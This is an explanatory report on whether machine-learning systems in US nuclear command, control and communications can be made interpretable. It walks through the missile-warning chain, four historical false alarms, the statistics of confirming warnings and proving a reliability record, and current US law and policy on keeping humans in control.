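# Interpretable AI in nuclear command and control, and the conflict with systems that adapt

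## Nuclear command and control and the software inside it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on a response and directs its nuclear forces. Software has been part of it since the 1950s, and for most of that time the software followed rules that engineers had written and could read. Armed forces now want to add machine learning, in which a computer derives its behaviour from examples. Officials and outside analysts also want the people who rely on such software to understand why it produced a given output. These goals conflict because the most capable learned systems are hard to interpret, and the conflict is worse when a system has to keep changing to cope with new missiles, sensors and deceptions.

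Most of the public evidence is American, and what is true of American software may not be true of software in other nuclear-armed states. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that these states organise command and control differently. Russia, like the United States, runs a vast network from the Cold War under a single decision-maker. China has a simpler system with less old hardware to refit, while India and Pakistan place authority in collective bodies and keep their command hubs close to the political leadership.

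### Authority and the machinery that carries it

American doctrine separates nuclear command and control (NC2) from nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3). NC2 is the president's authority, as commander in chief, to direct nuclear operations through an established chain of command. NC3 is everything that makes that authority effective, including phone lines. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, counts over 250 components, among them satellites, radars, airborne command posts, undersea cables and the receivers aboard submarines and bombers. Separate military communities added these components over decades without an overall design, and most of them also serve conventional forces.

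The distinction matters for AI because a government can promise that no machine will ever hold nuclear authority and still use machine learning almost anywhere in NC3. The president would still decide, but based on information that software had assembled.

American systems must meet what officials call the always/never rule. Weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and they must never launch or detonate without that order or by accident. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, gives the formal names for these requirements, positive control and negative control, and ties both to nuclear surety, the US programme for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. The two requirements conflict in practice, because a lock that makes an unauthorised launch harder can also jam when a real order arrives.

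The rule also does not prevent a launch that a president orders because of a false warning. The order would be genuine, so negative control as Hays defines it would have held. Preventing such a launch depends on the quality of the warning and on people's ability to question it.

### One warning, from launch to order

The *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Biden administration's public statement of nuclear policy, lists five essential functions of nuclear command and control:

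- detection, warning and attack characterisation
- adaptive nuclear planning
- decision-making conferencing
- receiving and executing presidential orders
- enabling the management and direction of forces

A 2020 Pentagon handbook divides the work slightly differently, into situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. Writers sometimes mix up the two lists.

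Suppose an intercontinental ballistic missile is launched from a silo in Eurasia. Cortino and Murphy put the flight time to the continental United States at under thirty minutes, a figure they give for the first Soviet missiles of 1957. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the engine within minutes of liftoff, during the boost phase. Computers compare the signal with preset thresholds, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic path, and automatically generate an alert when the signal exceeds them. After the engine burns out, ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom take over tracking.

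For the next stage, assessment, Saltini and colleagues describe a system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, which merges the sensor feeds and characterises the threat, while other programs compute the trajectory, the likely point of impact and the time left. Analysts compare the tracks with intelligence to try to establish whether the alarm is real. The United States has long kept the body that assesses an attack, the joint US–Canadian aerospace defence command (NORAD), separate from the body that would carry out a response. The latter was Strategic Air Command during the Cold War and is now its successor, US Strategic Command (STRATCOM). Hays describes the separation as a guard against automatic or accidental launch.

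The warning travels to command centres such as the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and the president joins senior civilian and military leaders in a conference over a secure voice network. The participants need options, which come from planning. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports November 2024 remarks on the speed of planning by General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, who said he would much rather ask a president to wait a couple of minutes for options than a couple of hours. With a missile already in flight, even a couple of minutes is a noticeable share of the time available, so the president would presumably choose among existing plans.

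If the president decides to respond, software then composes an Emergency Action Message, an authenticated instruction to the forces. STRATCOM's operations centre in Omaha can pass it to silos, bombers and submarines. Very-low-frequency transmitters at about ten fixed sites reach submerged submarines, and E-6B aircraft can relay orders if an enemy has destroyed the ground stations. Automated status reports, which are part of the fifth function, tell commanders which forces are ready.

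The published figures cover the beginning and end of this sequence better than its middle. According to TWZ, the president would have tens of minutes at best, and possibly far fewer, to review options and choose one. The upper part of that range is impossible in this example, because the missile's flight lasts less than half an hour and detection, confirmation, the conference and the transmission of the order must also fit within it. Neither TWZ nor Cortino and Murphy say how many minutes the assessment or the conference would take, so any figure for how long an officer would have to read a machine's explanation is an estimate.

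### Why two kinds of sensor

An infrared satellite and a radar can check each other because the satellite detects heat from burning fuel, while the radar detects its own radio pulses reflected from a solid object. Sunlight on high cloud may look like a missile plume to an infrared detector, but it produces no radar echo on a ballistic path. If, for example, each type of sensor gave a false alarm on one occasion in 1,000 and the errors were unrelated, both would give false alarms together about once in a million occasions.

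Defense Department guidance, issued after false warnings in 1979 and 1980, refers to "two independent information sources using different physical principles". It is less clear how strictly this practice is required. Saltini and colleagues write that the system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Hays also describes a second source as a requirement and calls this "dual phenomenology", though he notes that the term does not appear in unclassified government documents. In the guidance he quotes, a second source only helps to clarify the situation and make the assessment as credible as possible. He also allows that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president. A fair reading is that people may begin to act on one sensor but need two for high confidence, which takes longer because the radar detects the missile later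 than the satellite does.

The arithmetic above works only while the errors are independent. A fault in the software that merges the two feeds can corrupt both lines of evidence at once. A learned model that takes in infrared and radar data together and returns one confidence score would carry the same risk. Whether an operator can still see what each sensor contributed then becomes a safety question, however accurate the model is on average.

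### What written rules have long done

Automation in nuclear command and control is older than the intercontinental missile. In the 1950s the United States built the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), one of the first computer networks, which linked early warning to the centres that controlled fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles. SAGE dealt with bombers, and the existing Arctic radars could not detect ballistic missiles, so the Air Force built the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a set of large radars completed in 1961. The first Defense Support Program satellite added infrared warning from orbit in 1970, and the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) now does that job.

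Much of the processing around these sensors is automatic too. Saltini and colleagues list programs that assess attacks, draft orders, track force readiness, and aid decisions by laying out options and their consequences. None of these programs can order a launch.

Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that missile warning relies mostly on rule-based software. This software identifies a launch and its trajectory and passes the result to human operators, who validate it. They add that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. The demand for understandable AI thus applies an old standard to a new kind of software that has much more trouble meeting it.

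### Machine learning, in use and on paper

In its 2025 posture statement, STRATCOM commits to using AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human in the loop for actions critical to a presidential decision. By contrast, Mishra and Reiner point out that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review contained no direct mention of AI.

Evidence of actual use is more limited than the statements. Mishra and Reiner name one warning system in their survey of past uses: Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, previously held in separate systems, into a common picture. Their account relies on a March 2021 press report, which credited Pathfinder with faster threat assessment. It does not establish what kind of model Pathfinder uses, or whether the output feeds into nuclear warning rather than the routine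 watch on North American airspace.

The most detailed recent plan comes from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. In September 2026 it asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine", according to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The software would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports. It would have to display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Its alerts would include confidence scores and could go to an analyst, a supervising human or a fully automated workflow. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) adds that the tools must give high-confidence notifications about closely spaced objects even when the data are degraded.

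Neither account mentions nuclear forces, but the plan bears on NC3 because missile warning and missile defence share sensors. The two outlets list readable displays and confidence scores among the requirements, but not a stated reason for an alert. From a score of 0.97, an operator can see how confident the software is on its own scale, but not whether the radar data supported the alert.

Officers have proposed other uses. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command told a conference in 2025 that AI should pick the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces, because a human operator could not tell which of many signal paths an enemy had compromised. He also said that a human must stay in the loop, because AI is only as good as its data and corrupt data may go unnoticed. These remarks are hard to reconcile, because an operator who cannot work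 out the safest route unaided cannot check the AI's choice either, unless the choice comes with a reason the operator can test.

The table sorts the main items by how far each has got.

| Use | Status | Public basis |
|---|---|---|
| Launch detection by written rules | Fielded | Mishra and Reiner |
| Automated attack assessment, readiness reports, drafting of orders | Fielded; no claim that they use machine learning | Saltini and colleagues |
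| Pathfinder sensor fusion at NORAD | In use by 2021, on a press account | Mishra and Reiner |
| AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic at US nuclear weapons laboratories | Under test, for research tasks and risk evaluation | Saltini and colleagues |
| AI-enabled decision support for STRATCOM's leaders | In development as of October 2024 | TWZ, quoting Cotton |
| Northrop Grumman and the AI firm Camgian, AI for air and missile defence | Partnership announced July 2026 | Military Times |
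| Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Proposed; responses due 24 September 2026 | Military Times, ExecutiveGov |
| Message routing, predictive maintenance | Proposed by serving officers | TWZ |
| AI fusion across US and allied radars | Proposed | Hays |

Secrecy makes this inventory less reliable. Hays notes that the directives governing the formal certification of NC3 systems are classified, as is official information about defence alert levels. Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that they had to piece together their account from open sources. For example, they expect the next version of a Navy data link to include AI. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, does not mention AI, so they infer this from STRATCOM's general statements. They may well be right. The lack of any public record of a deep network in the American missile-warning chain is likewise weak evidence that none is there.

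### The terms, with one example

The rest of the subject depends on a few terms that writers often use loosely, and a hypothetical example can make their meanings clear. An infrared satellite detects a hot spot in a region that contains missile silos, and software has to classify it as a launch or something else.

A **written rule** is an instruction that a person wrote. Here, the rule might be to raise an alert if the spot stays brighter than a threshold *T* for ten seconds and moves like a rising missile. An officer can check each condition against the data to see why the alert was raised.

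A **deep neural network** detects launches with many layers of arithmetic. Its input, *x*, is the pixel brightnesses over several seconds. The first layer computes *h*₁ = *f*(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁), where *W*₁ is a large table of numbers, *b*₁ is a list of numbers and *f* is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The next layer does the same to *h*₁ with its own numbers, and so on until the last layer gives a score between 0 and 1. The numbers in these tables and lists are the network's parameters, and a training procedure sets them rather than an engineer. Engineers supply labelled recordings (launches, wildfires, gas flares), and the procedure adjusts the parameters step by step until the scores match the labels well. No single parameter has to correspond to anything like "plume" or "threshold".

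Mishra and Reiner, like many writers on military AI, distinguish rule-based systems from others by calling them deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. A neural network with fixed parameters can also be deterministic. This repeatability helps testers but doesn't make the network's computation readable.

An **interpretable model** is a model that a trained person can follow directly from input to output. It need not be handwritten. A computer could learn a scorecard from the same recordings, and the officer could add up the points herself. The scorecard might give three points for brightness, two for duration and two for upward motion, subtract four if the spot lies on a known gas flare, and trigger an alert at five points or more.

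An **explanation** is an account of why the system gave its output. For the scorecard, the sum is the explanation. For the network, a separate method has to produce a **post-hoc explanation** afterwards, such as a picture highlighting the pixels that most influenced the score. Suppose the highlighted pixels trace the outline of a flame, and the officer concludes that the network has detected a rocket plume. If the score actually depended on the spot's location inside a silo field, her explanation is not **faithful**, meaning that it does not match the computation. The same network could raise the same alarm over a brush fire among the silos, and the picture would give her no reason to doubt it.

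**Distribution shift** is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. An adversary can cause it with a new booster that burns cooler or for a shorter time. Routine procurement can also cause it. The Space Force plans to replace SBIRS with a new generation of infrared satellites, and a network trained on images from the old detectors may score images from the new ones badly. Shift affects written rules too, because a *T* that was right for the old detector may be wrong for the new one, but with written rules an engineer can see that *T* needs to change.

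**Adaptation** is any change in a fielded system's behaviour to fit new conditions. The Defense Innovation Unit is asking for it when it complains that existing tools struggle to "keep threat models current". Engineers may retrain the network on recordings of the new booster and install the new version after approval, leaving a **frozen model** in service between updates. The software may instead keep its formula and adjust only an internal estimate, such as the average background brightness over the past hour, which it subtracts from the signal before applying the rule. Or the network may keep changing its own parameters while in operation, which is **online learning**. The numbers in *W*₁ then change during the day, and an explanation that engineers checked in the morning may not describe the computation the system performs that evening.

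## Why operators want to know the reason for a warning

People who ask for an "explainable" warning system may want different things. A watch officer wants reasons to believe or doubt an alarm while missiles may be in flight. An engineer wants to find faults before the system enters service. After an incident, an investigator wants to know what went wrong, and a legislator wants to know who should answer for it. One explanation rarely suits all of them, because they differ in how much time they have and how much detail they can use.

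| Purpose | Who needs it | When | How much detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting an output in a crisis | Watch officers, commanders, the president's advisers | Within a minute or two | Very little: which sensors reported, whether they are working, what evidence is missing |
| Finding faults before fielding | Engineers and testers | Over months | As much as they can get, down to training data and parameters |
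| Investigating an incident | Technical investigators | Days to years later | An exact record of inputs, software version and outputs |
| Holding someone accountable | Congress, inspectors, superior officers | Months to years later | A plain account of the cause, and of who approved what on which evidence |

The times and levels of detail are inferences from past incidents. Participants at a February 2025 workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging where AI belongs in NC3, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). Presenters worried more about outputs meant for rapid decisions, which nobody could validate in time, than about outputs that people could validate without time pressure.

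In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force lieutenant general, warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. He wants national leaders to understand what part, if any, AI played in the advice they receive. This is hard because an analyst outside NC3 may use a language model on an assessment that later feeds into nuclear planning without any note of where it came from.

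An officer may also need a reason to believe an alarm, because someone who discounts every machine output will dismiss true warnings as readily as false ones. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise in which players had more confidence in human sources of decision support than in machine ones. The researchers could not tell whether unfamiliarity was the reason.

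Finding faults requires far more detail, and it can catch errors that accuracy figures don't show. In a well-known medical case, a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but it ranked patients with asthma as being at lower risk of death than average. Asthma patients in the training data had died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Using the score to decide who could go home would have endangered these patients, and no accuracy test on similar records would have revealed the problem.

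STRATCOM's policy, in the 2025 statement that Hays quotes, is that AI will remain subordinate to "the authority and accountability vested in humans". It is hard to see how an officer could fairly be held accountable for a judgement she had no way to examine.

### What people checked in four false alarms

The oldest case has the thinnest public record. In October 1960, an early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. People quickly understood that the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). In a familiar retelling, an officer asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York.

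A radar computes distance from the time an echo takes to return. The moon's echo takes about two and a half seconds, and if the radar has sent more pulses in the meantime, the software can match the echo to the wrong pulse and compute a much shorter distance. This is probably what happened at Thule. An explanation of the calculation would have helped engineers before the radar entered service, because one of them might have asked what would happen when a very large, distant object crossed the beam. The crew only needed to know that the moon was in front of the antenna.

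At about 3 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD in Colorado showed hundreds of Soviet missiles on their way, according to UPI (2019). Accounts of the number differ. Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter, included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*, mentions over 200 submarine-launched missiles. Robert Gates, later a defense secretary, recalled in his memoirs that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was first told of 250 missiles and then of 2,200. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches.

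The crews checked the sensors. Brown wrote that officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within sixty seconds, because critical data also reached them from the sensors without passing through NORAD's computers. The infrared satellites and the radars were both working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars showed no missiles from submarines. According to Brown, the final judgement that the attack was spurious came less than six minutes after the first alarm.

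Brown's account of the timing may be too reassuring. According to the headline of another National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the warning appeared. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and Brown was writing partly to reassure the president. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that relations with Moscow were calm enough for people to be sceptical from the start. Brown also told Carter that no American nuclear force had gone to a higher state of alert, but another account from the Union of Concerned Scientists says missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. All sides agree that the president's airborne command post took off, and the president was not aboard.

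The data on the screens came from a simulated attack. Many accounts, including the Union of Concerned Scientists', say that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive calls that a distortion. Staff were running attack-simulation software to test NORAD's computers, and it "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could replicate the exact failure, and in a summary to the Air Force he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

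The difference between these stories matters for accountability because they call for different remedies. Better discipline would address the problem if a technician picked up the wrong tape. But if the fault lay in testing on a live warning computer, NORAD needed a separate computer for tests, which it had already requested and failed to get for lack of funds. The tape story is an institutional example of an unfaithful explanation, since it is plausible and easy to grasp but leads to the wrong repair.

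The crews in 1979 needed to know where the data came from. An explanation of the detection algorithm would not have helped them, and might have done harm, because the software was processing a realistic attack scenario. Even if a modern network had faithfully highlighted the features that drove its output, it would have highlighted realistic missile tracks.

### A chip that changed zeros to twos

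The third alarm is the best documented, because two senators investigated it within months. Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe the night of 3 June 1980 almost minute by minute in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At about 2:26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The crew telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, and the duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's command post received its own indications of an attack from submarines.

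Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were wrong, because no sensor had detected a missile. The numbers on the screens also did not follow a sequence that a real attack would produce, and the displays differed significantly from one command post to another.

NORAD then tried to reproduce the fault by running its computers in the same configuration. The fault recurred on 6 June and caused a second false alert, which again sent the bomber crews to start their engines. Investigators traced it to an integrated circuit in a multiplexer, a device that put the results of NORAD's analysis into messages for the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously to test the lines, in the same format it would use in an attack, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random.

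Even this diagnosis was not certain. The National Security Archive reports that Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and that Carter put an exclamation mark in the margin. Engineers also audited more than 3,000 wires, and several laboratory analyses found that tarnish on the chip's pins had not contributed to the failure, according to the engineers' list of completed work in Hart and Goldwater.

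The analysis computer, which did the work that a machine-learning model might do today, had made no error. An explanation of its reasoning would have been correct but irrelevant to the alarm. At the time, NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other posts, so the repairs focused on tracing messages. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at GAO, lists programs that follow each message through its preparation to confirm that the output matches the input, a new display of everything NORAD transmits, and a different format for line tests. Strategic Air Command also told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the bombers.

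Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country had in no way come close to unleashing nuclear war, but GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators also asked whether crews busy sorting out stray data could have coped if a real attack had followed.

The fourth alarm, on 26 September 1983, was Soviet. A satellite warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. The story rests largely on Petrov's later interviews, so the evidence is weaker than for the American alarms of 1979 and 1980. He recalled that the system had given the alert its highest reliability rating. He doubted the alert because a first strike would involve far more than five missiles, the system was new, and nothing else confirmed the launches. The usual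 explanation is that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's view.

An explanation of the algorithm might have helped Petrov, who was on duty. The satellite had detected a real signal but the software had misread it, and the alert's reliability rating gave him nothing he could test. If his display had shown the angle of the sun and that the alert depended on brightness alone, he would have had a specific reason for doubt instead of a general suspicion.

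Of the four alarms, only those of 1960 and 1983 came from software that misinterpreted something a sensor had really detected. The causes of the other two arose before the analysis in 1979 and after it in 1980, so an explanation of the model alone would have missed them.

### What one alarm is worth

Some arithmetic shows why the origin of an alarm matters so much. The numbers are invented, since real ones are secret. Suppose that on any given day the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 100,000. A warning system detects 99% of attacks, and on a day without an attack it gives a false alarm with probability 0.1%. Bayes' rule, which combines an initial probability with new evidence, gives

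P(attack | alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. The result surprises most people, because the system sounds excellent. Counting days makes it easier to see. In ten million days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. An officer facing one alarm cannot tell which of these 10,099 days she is living through, and only 99 of them are real.

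If a second system of the same quality makes errors independently of the first, it confirms 98 of the 99 real attacks and only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. When both systems give an alarm, the chance of a real attack is therefore 98 in 108, or about 91%.

If both systems rely on the same flawed evidence, the second repeats every false alarm from the first. There are then 98 alarms for real attacks and 10,000 false ones, so the probability of a real attack stays near 1%. The officer sees the same two alarms whether or not the systems share evidence, and needs to know what evidence produced them to tell whether that probability is 1% or 91%.

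Even a few shared faults make agreement between two warning systems much weaker evidence of an attack. Suppose that only 1 in 100 of the first system's false alarms comes from a fault that also affects the second. The second system then repeats those 100 false alarms, plus about 10 by coincidence, and the probability that a warning from both systems reflects a real attack falls from 91% to about 47%. This is the quantitative reason to confirm a warning with two kinds of sensor, and to worry about any software that handles both feeds.

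On 3 June 1980, alarms appeared at both Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. They looked like two separate warnings, but both came through one multiplexer. The crews could partly tell this from their screens, because a faulty chip was inserting the digit 2 at random and the command posts saw different numbers. If the fault had put the same number in the same place on every line, the crews would not have had that clue.

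If the second system is working and reports nothing, the probability of an attack falls from 1% to about 1 in 10,000, because a working system would miss only one attack in a hundred. Checking whether other sensors had detected an attack mattered most in both American alarms, but this check depends on knowing that those sensors are working. Brown took care to tell Carter that the satellites and radars had been operating normally.

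The result in this example depends heavily on the assumed chance of attack before the alarm. In a crisis, an officer might reasonably put the daily chance at 1 in 1,000, and a single alarm would then raise it to about 50%. The example also assumes a lower false-alarm rate than the historical one. Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences, the emergency meetings that bring in senior officers, from the start of 1979 to their report in October 1980. That is about one every five months, and none concerned an attack. At that rate, with the original daily chance of 1 in 100,000, an alarm serious enough to cause such a meeting would mean about a 1 in 600 chance of a real attack.

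The most useful explanation for the person on watch is short. It lists the raw sources behind the alarm, what each contributed, and which working sensors detected nothing. The model's inner workings matter to her mainly when they show that two apparently separate sources are the same one.

### The case for trusting a good record

There is a serious argument that none of this requires the model itself to be understandable. The most developed version of the argument comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood, but trials showed that both drugs worked. Meanwhile, treatments with persuasive explanations have hurt people. For a long time, surgeons removed as much tissue as they could from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would prevent recurrence, until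 trials showed the theory was false. On this view, a hospital that picks a less accurate model because doctors can follow it is sacrificing patients' lives for a feeling of understanding, and it should demand careful testing instead.

Clinicians and ethicists still disagree about when medical AI needs to be explainable. The literature review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds a compelling case against black-box algorithms that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks an explanation. The Hastings Center essay *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* takes a middle position. It argues that even an approximate explanation of the model can make the clinician and software more accurate together, and can help the clinician justify a decision.

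The argument also applies fairly well to the armed forces. Soldiers rely on plenty of equipment without knowing how it works, because others have tested it. Detailed explanations mostly help the engineers who design and repair a system. An operator may benefit more from training in when it fails. A detector that is easier to interpret but less accurate could also miss an attack or give more false alarms.

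American commanders already depend on NC3 in roughly this way. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) quotes General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, who told Congress in March 2019 that in 27 months he had not once lost connectivity with the nuclear force. He added that "I really can't effectively explain that to you", because the system had been built some fifty years earlier along many different pathways. (Peter Hayes directs the Nautilus Institute and is not the Hays of *On the Precipice*.)

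STRATCOM measures the reliability of some parts of the command and control system. An instruction that Hayes obtained under freedom-of-information law requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and carry out every step in time. It also rates the radio link between airborne command posts and missile silos, with 99% connectivity as fully satisfactory and anything below 96% as unacceptable. Crews can test a radio link as often as they like, so its record is useful evidence of its reliability. Hayes objects that the calculation of whether a weapon will reach its target omits the probability that crews will receive and carry out the order, which leaves the overall probability unknown and may make commanders overconfident.

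### How long a clean record must be

Medical trials can show whether a treatment works because doctors treat many patients and soon learn how they fared. But no one has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on the United States, and serious false alarms are rare enough that a good warning system may go for years without one. A short period without errors is therefore weak evidence that a system is reliable.

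Suppose a system has a false-alarm probability of *p* each day and the days are independent. The chance of *n* days in a row without a false alarm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the largest value consistent with that record at the usual 95% confidence. For small *p*, this is close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, or 2.996/*n*. The upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is therefore about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

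Hyten's 27 months are about 820 days, so the rule puts the upper bound on the daily chance of losing connectivity at about 1 in 270. His good record was therefore still compatible with an average of one failure every nine months.

To show that a warning system gives a false alarm on fewer than 1 day in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 days without one, or 82 years. One false alarm during the test would extend it to about 130 years. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1 day in 10,000, an alarm would have only a 9% chance of indicating a real attack, using the earlier figure of 1 in 100,000 for the daily chance of attack.

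A warning system judges many events a day, but counting events instead of days leaves the wait at 82 years. By Hart and Goldwater's figures, NORAD held 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 on sensor readings and changes to the sensors, and 78 more on detections that might have threatened North America. If each of these 1,622 conferences is a trial, evidence accumulates more than four times as fast, but the error rate per trial must be lower by the same factor to keep the same number of false alarms per year.

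Detection is easier to test than false alarms, at least for single missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big Hole in NORAD* reported in the late Cold War that the warning centre received data on up to 600 real launches a year. If it missed none, a year of data would put the upper bound on the miss rate at 0.5%. But most were other countries' tests and space launches, and a system that detects launches one at a time might still fail against hundreds of missiles launched together with decoys and jamming.

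The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same throughout. GAO expected NORAD's replacement computers to last 10 to 15 years, so the hardware would wear out long before the record was complete. Each substantial change to the software restarts at least part of the count, so a proven record is hardest to obtain for the systems that change most.

### What simulation can add

Testers can replay recorded sensor data or generate artificial data, and a computer may get through 30,000 simulated days in an afternoon. They can also simulate disasters, such as a mass attack with half the radars out of action. After the 1979 alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a functional copy of NORAD's warning computers at a separate site. GAO noted that engineers could run stress tests there without touching the live system.

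Operators have had to distinguish simulated targets from real ones more than once. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events*, software mistook a simulated target for a real one on 5 March 1980, during tests of a new radar not yet in operation, and NORAD convened a conference to assess it.

Simulated days measure the error rate only under conditions someone thought to simulate. Suppose a simulator represents 99.9% of real days perfectly and the system never fails on any of them. On the remaining 0.1%, something happens that nobody modelled, and the system gives a false alarm on one in five of those days. Its true daily false-alarm rate is 0.001 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000, which is twice the target. Running another million simulated days would not change or reveal that rate.

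Most of the historical alarms fall in that remainder. Designers building a simulator in 1959 would probably have left out the moon, and designers in 1979 would have had no reason to include a chip that writes twos over zeros in a line test. Shanahan argues that no current model or simulation captures the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and he considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient.

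Understanding how a system works helps with the cases that trials miss in a way that more trials do not. An engineer who knows how a radar turns an echo's delay into a distance can ask how it would handle a very late echo, such as one from the moon, without having seen one. Knowing only that the radar passed 30,000 simulated days would give the engineer no particular reason to consider the moon.

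## What laws, policies and agreements require

No public, binding rule requires the AI in a nuclear warning or command system to be interpretable. Governments have promised to keep nuclear weapons under human control, but their calls for people to understand AI systems cover military AI in general. The classified directives for certifying these systems may be stricter.

An officer can control a warning without understanding it. Suppose she has to press a key before the infrared network's score of 0.97 goes any further. This arrangement satisfies a human-in-the-loop rule even if she doesn't know that the score came from the hot spot's location inside a silo field. It would fail a rule that required an interpretable model or a faithful explanation.

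### American nuclear policy

Congress addressed AI in nuclear command and control in Section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, the yearly law on military policy. *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, quotes the section's core statement that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress named three areas where AI might do so: the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. The Center reads this as a demand for meaningful human control. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) links the section to a promise Presidents Biden and Xi had made in Lima the month before.

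The section in the U.S. Congress' *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* is weaker than it sounds, because its heading begins "Sense of Congress", a label lawmakers use for opinions that create no duty, and its operative verb is "should". It also doesn't include early warning among the three places it lists. A network that misreads a brush fire could mislead a president without affecting a weapon, a message or the human action that follows. Sound warning is arguably part of the "integrity" of the safeguards, but even then the quoted policy contains nothing about explanation.

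In its 2025 posture statement to Congress, STRATCOM made a broader promise to keep a human in the loop. The promise, as quoted by Hays, covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. "Informing" includes warning and assessment. STRATCOM did not promise that the human would have access to the machine's reasons, and a later commander can revise the statement without a vote.

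The following year's act added little. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), Section 1533 orders a Pentagon team to write a framework for assessing AI models, including their compliance with the department's ethical principles. Section 6603 calls for standards for rating AI in common intelligence-agency uses on qualities such as transparency and accountability. Either section could affect NC3 indirectly, for instance when an analyst's AI-assisted assessment informs a nuclear plan. Neither this overview nor the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* lists a rule on AI in NC3, though both cover only selected provisions.

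The Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted a firmer rule for fiscal 2027. Its June text would prohibit AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The text omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang judged the Senate language's prospects uncertain.

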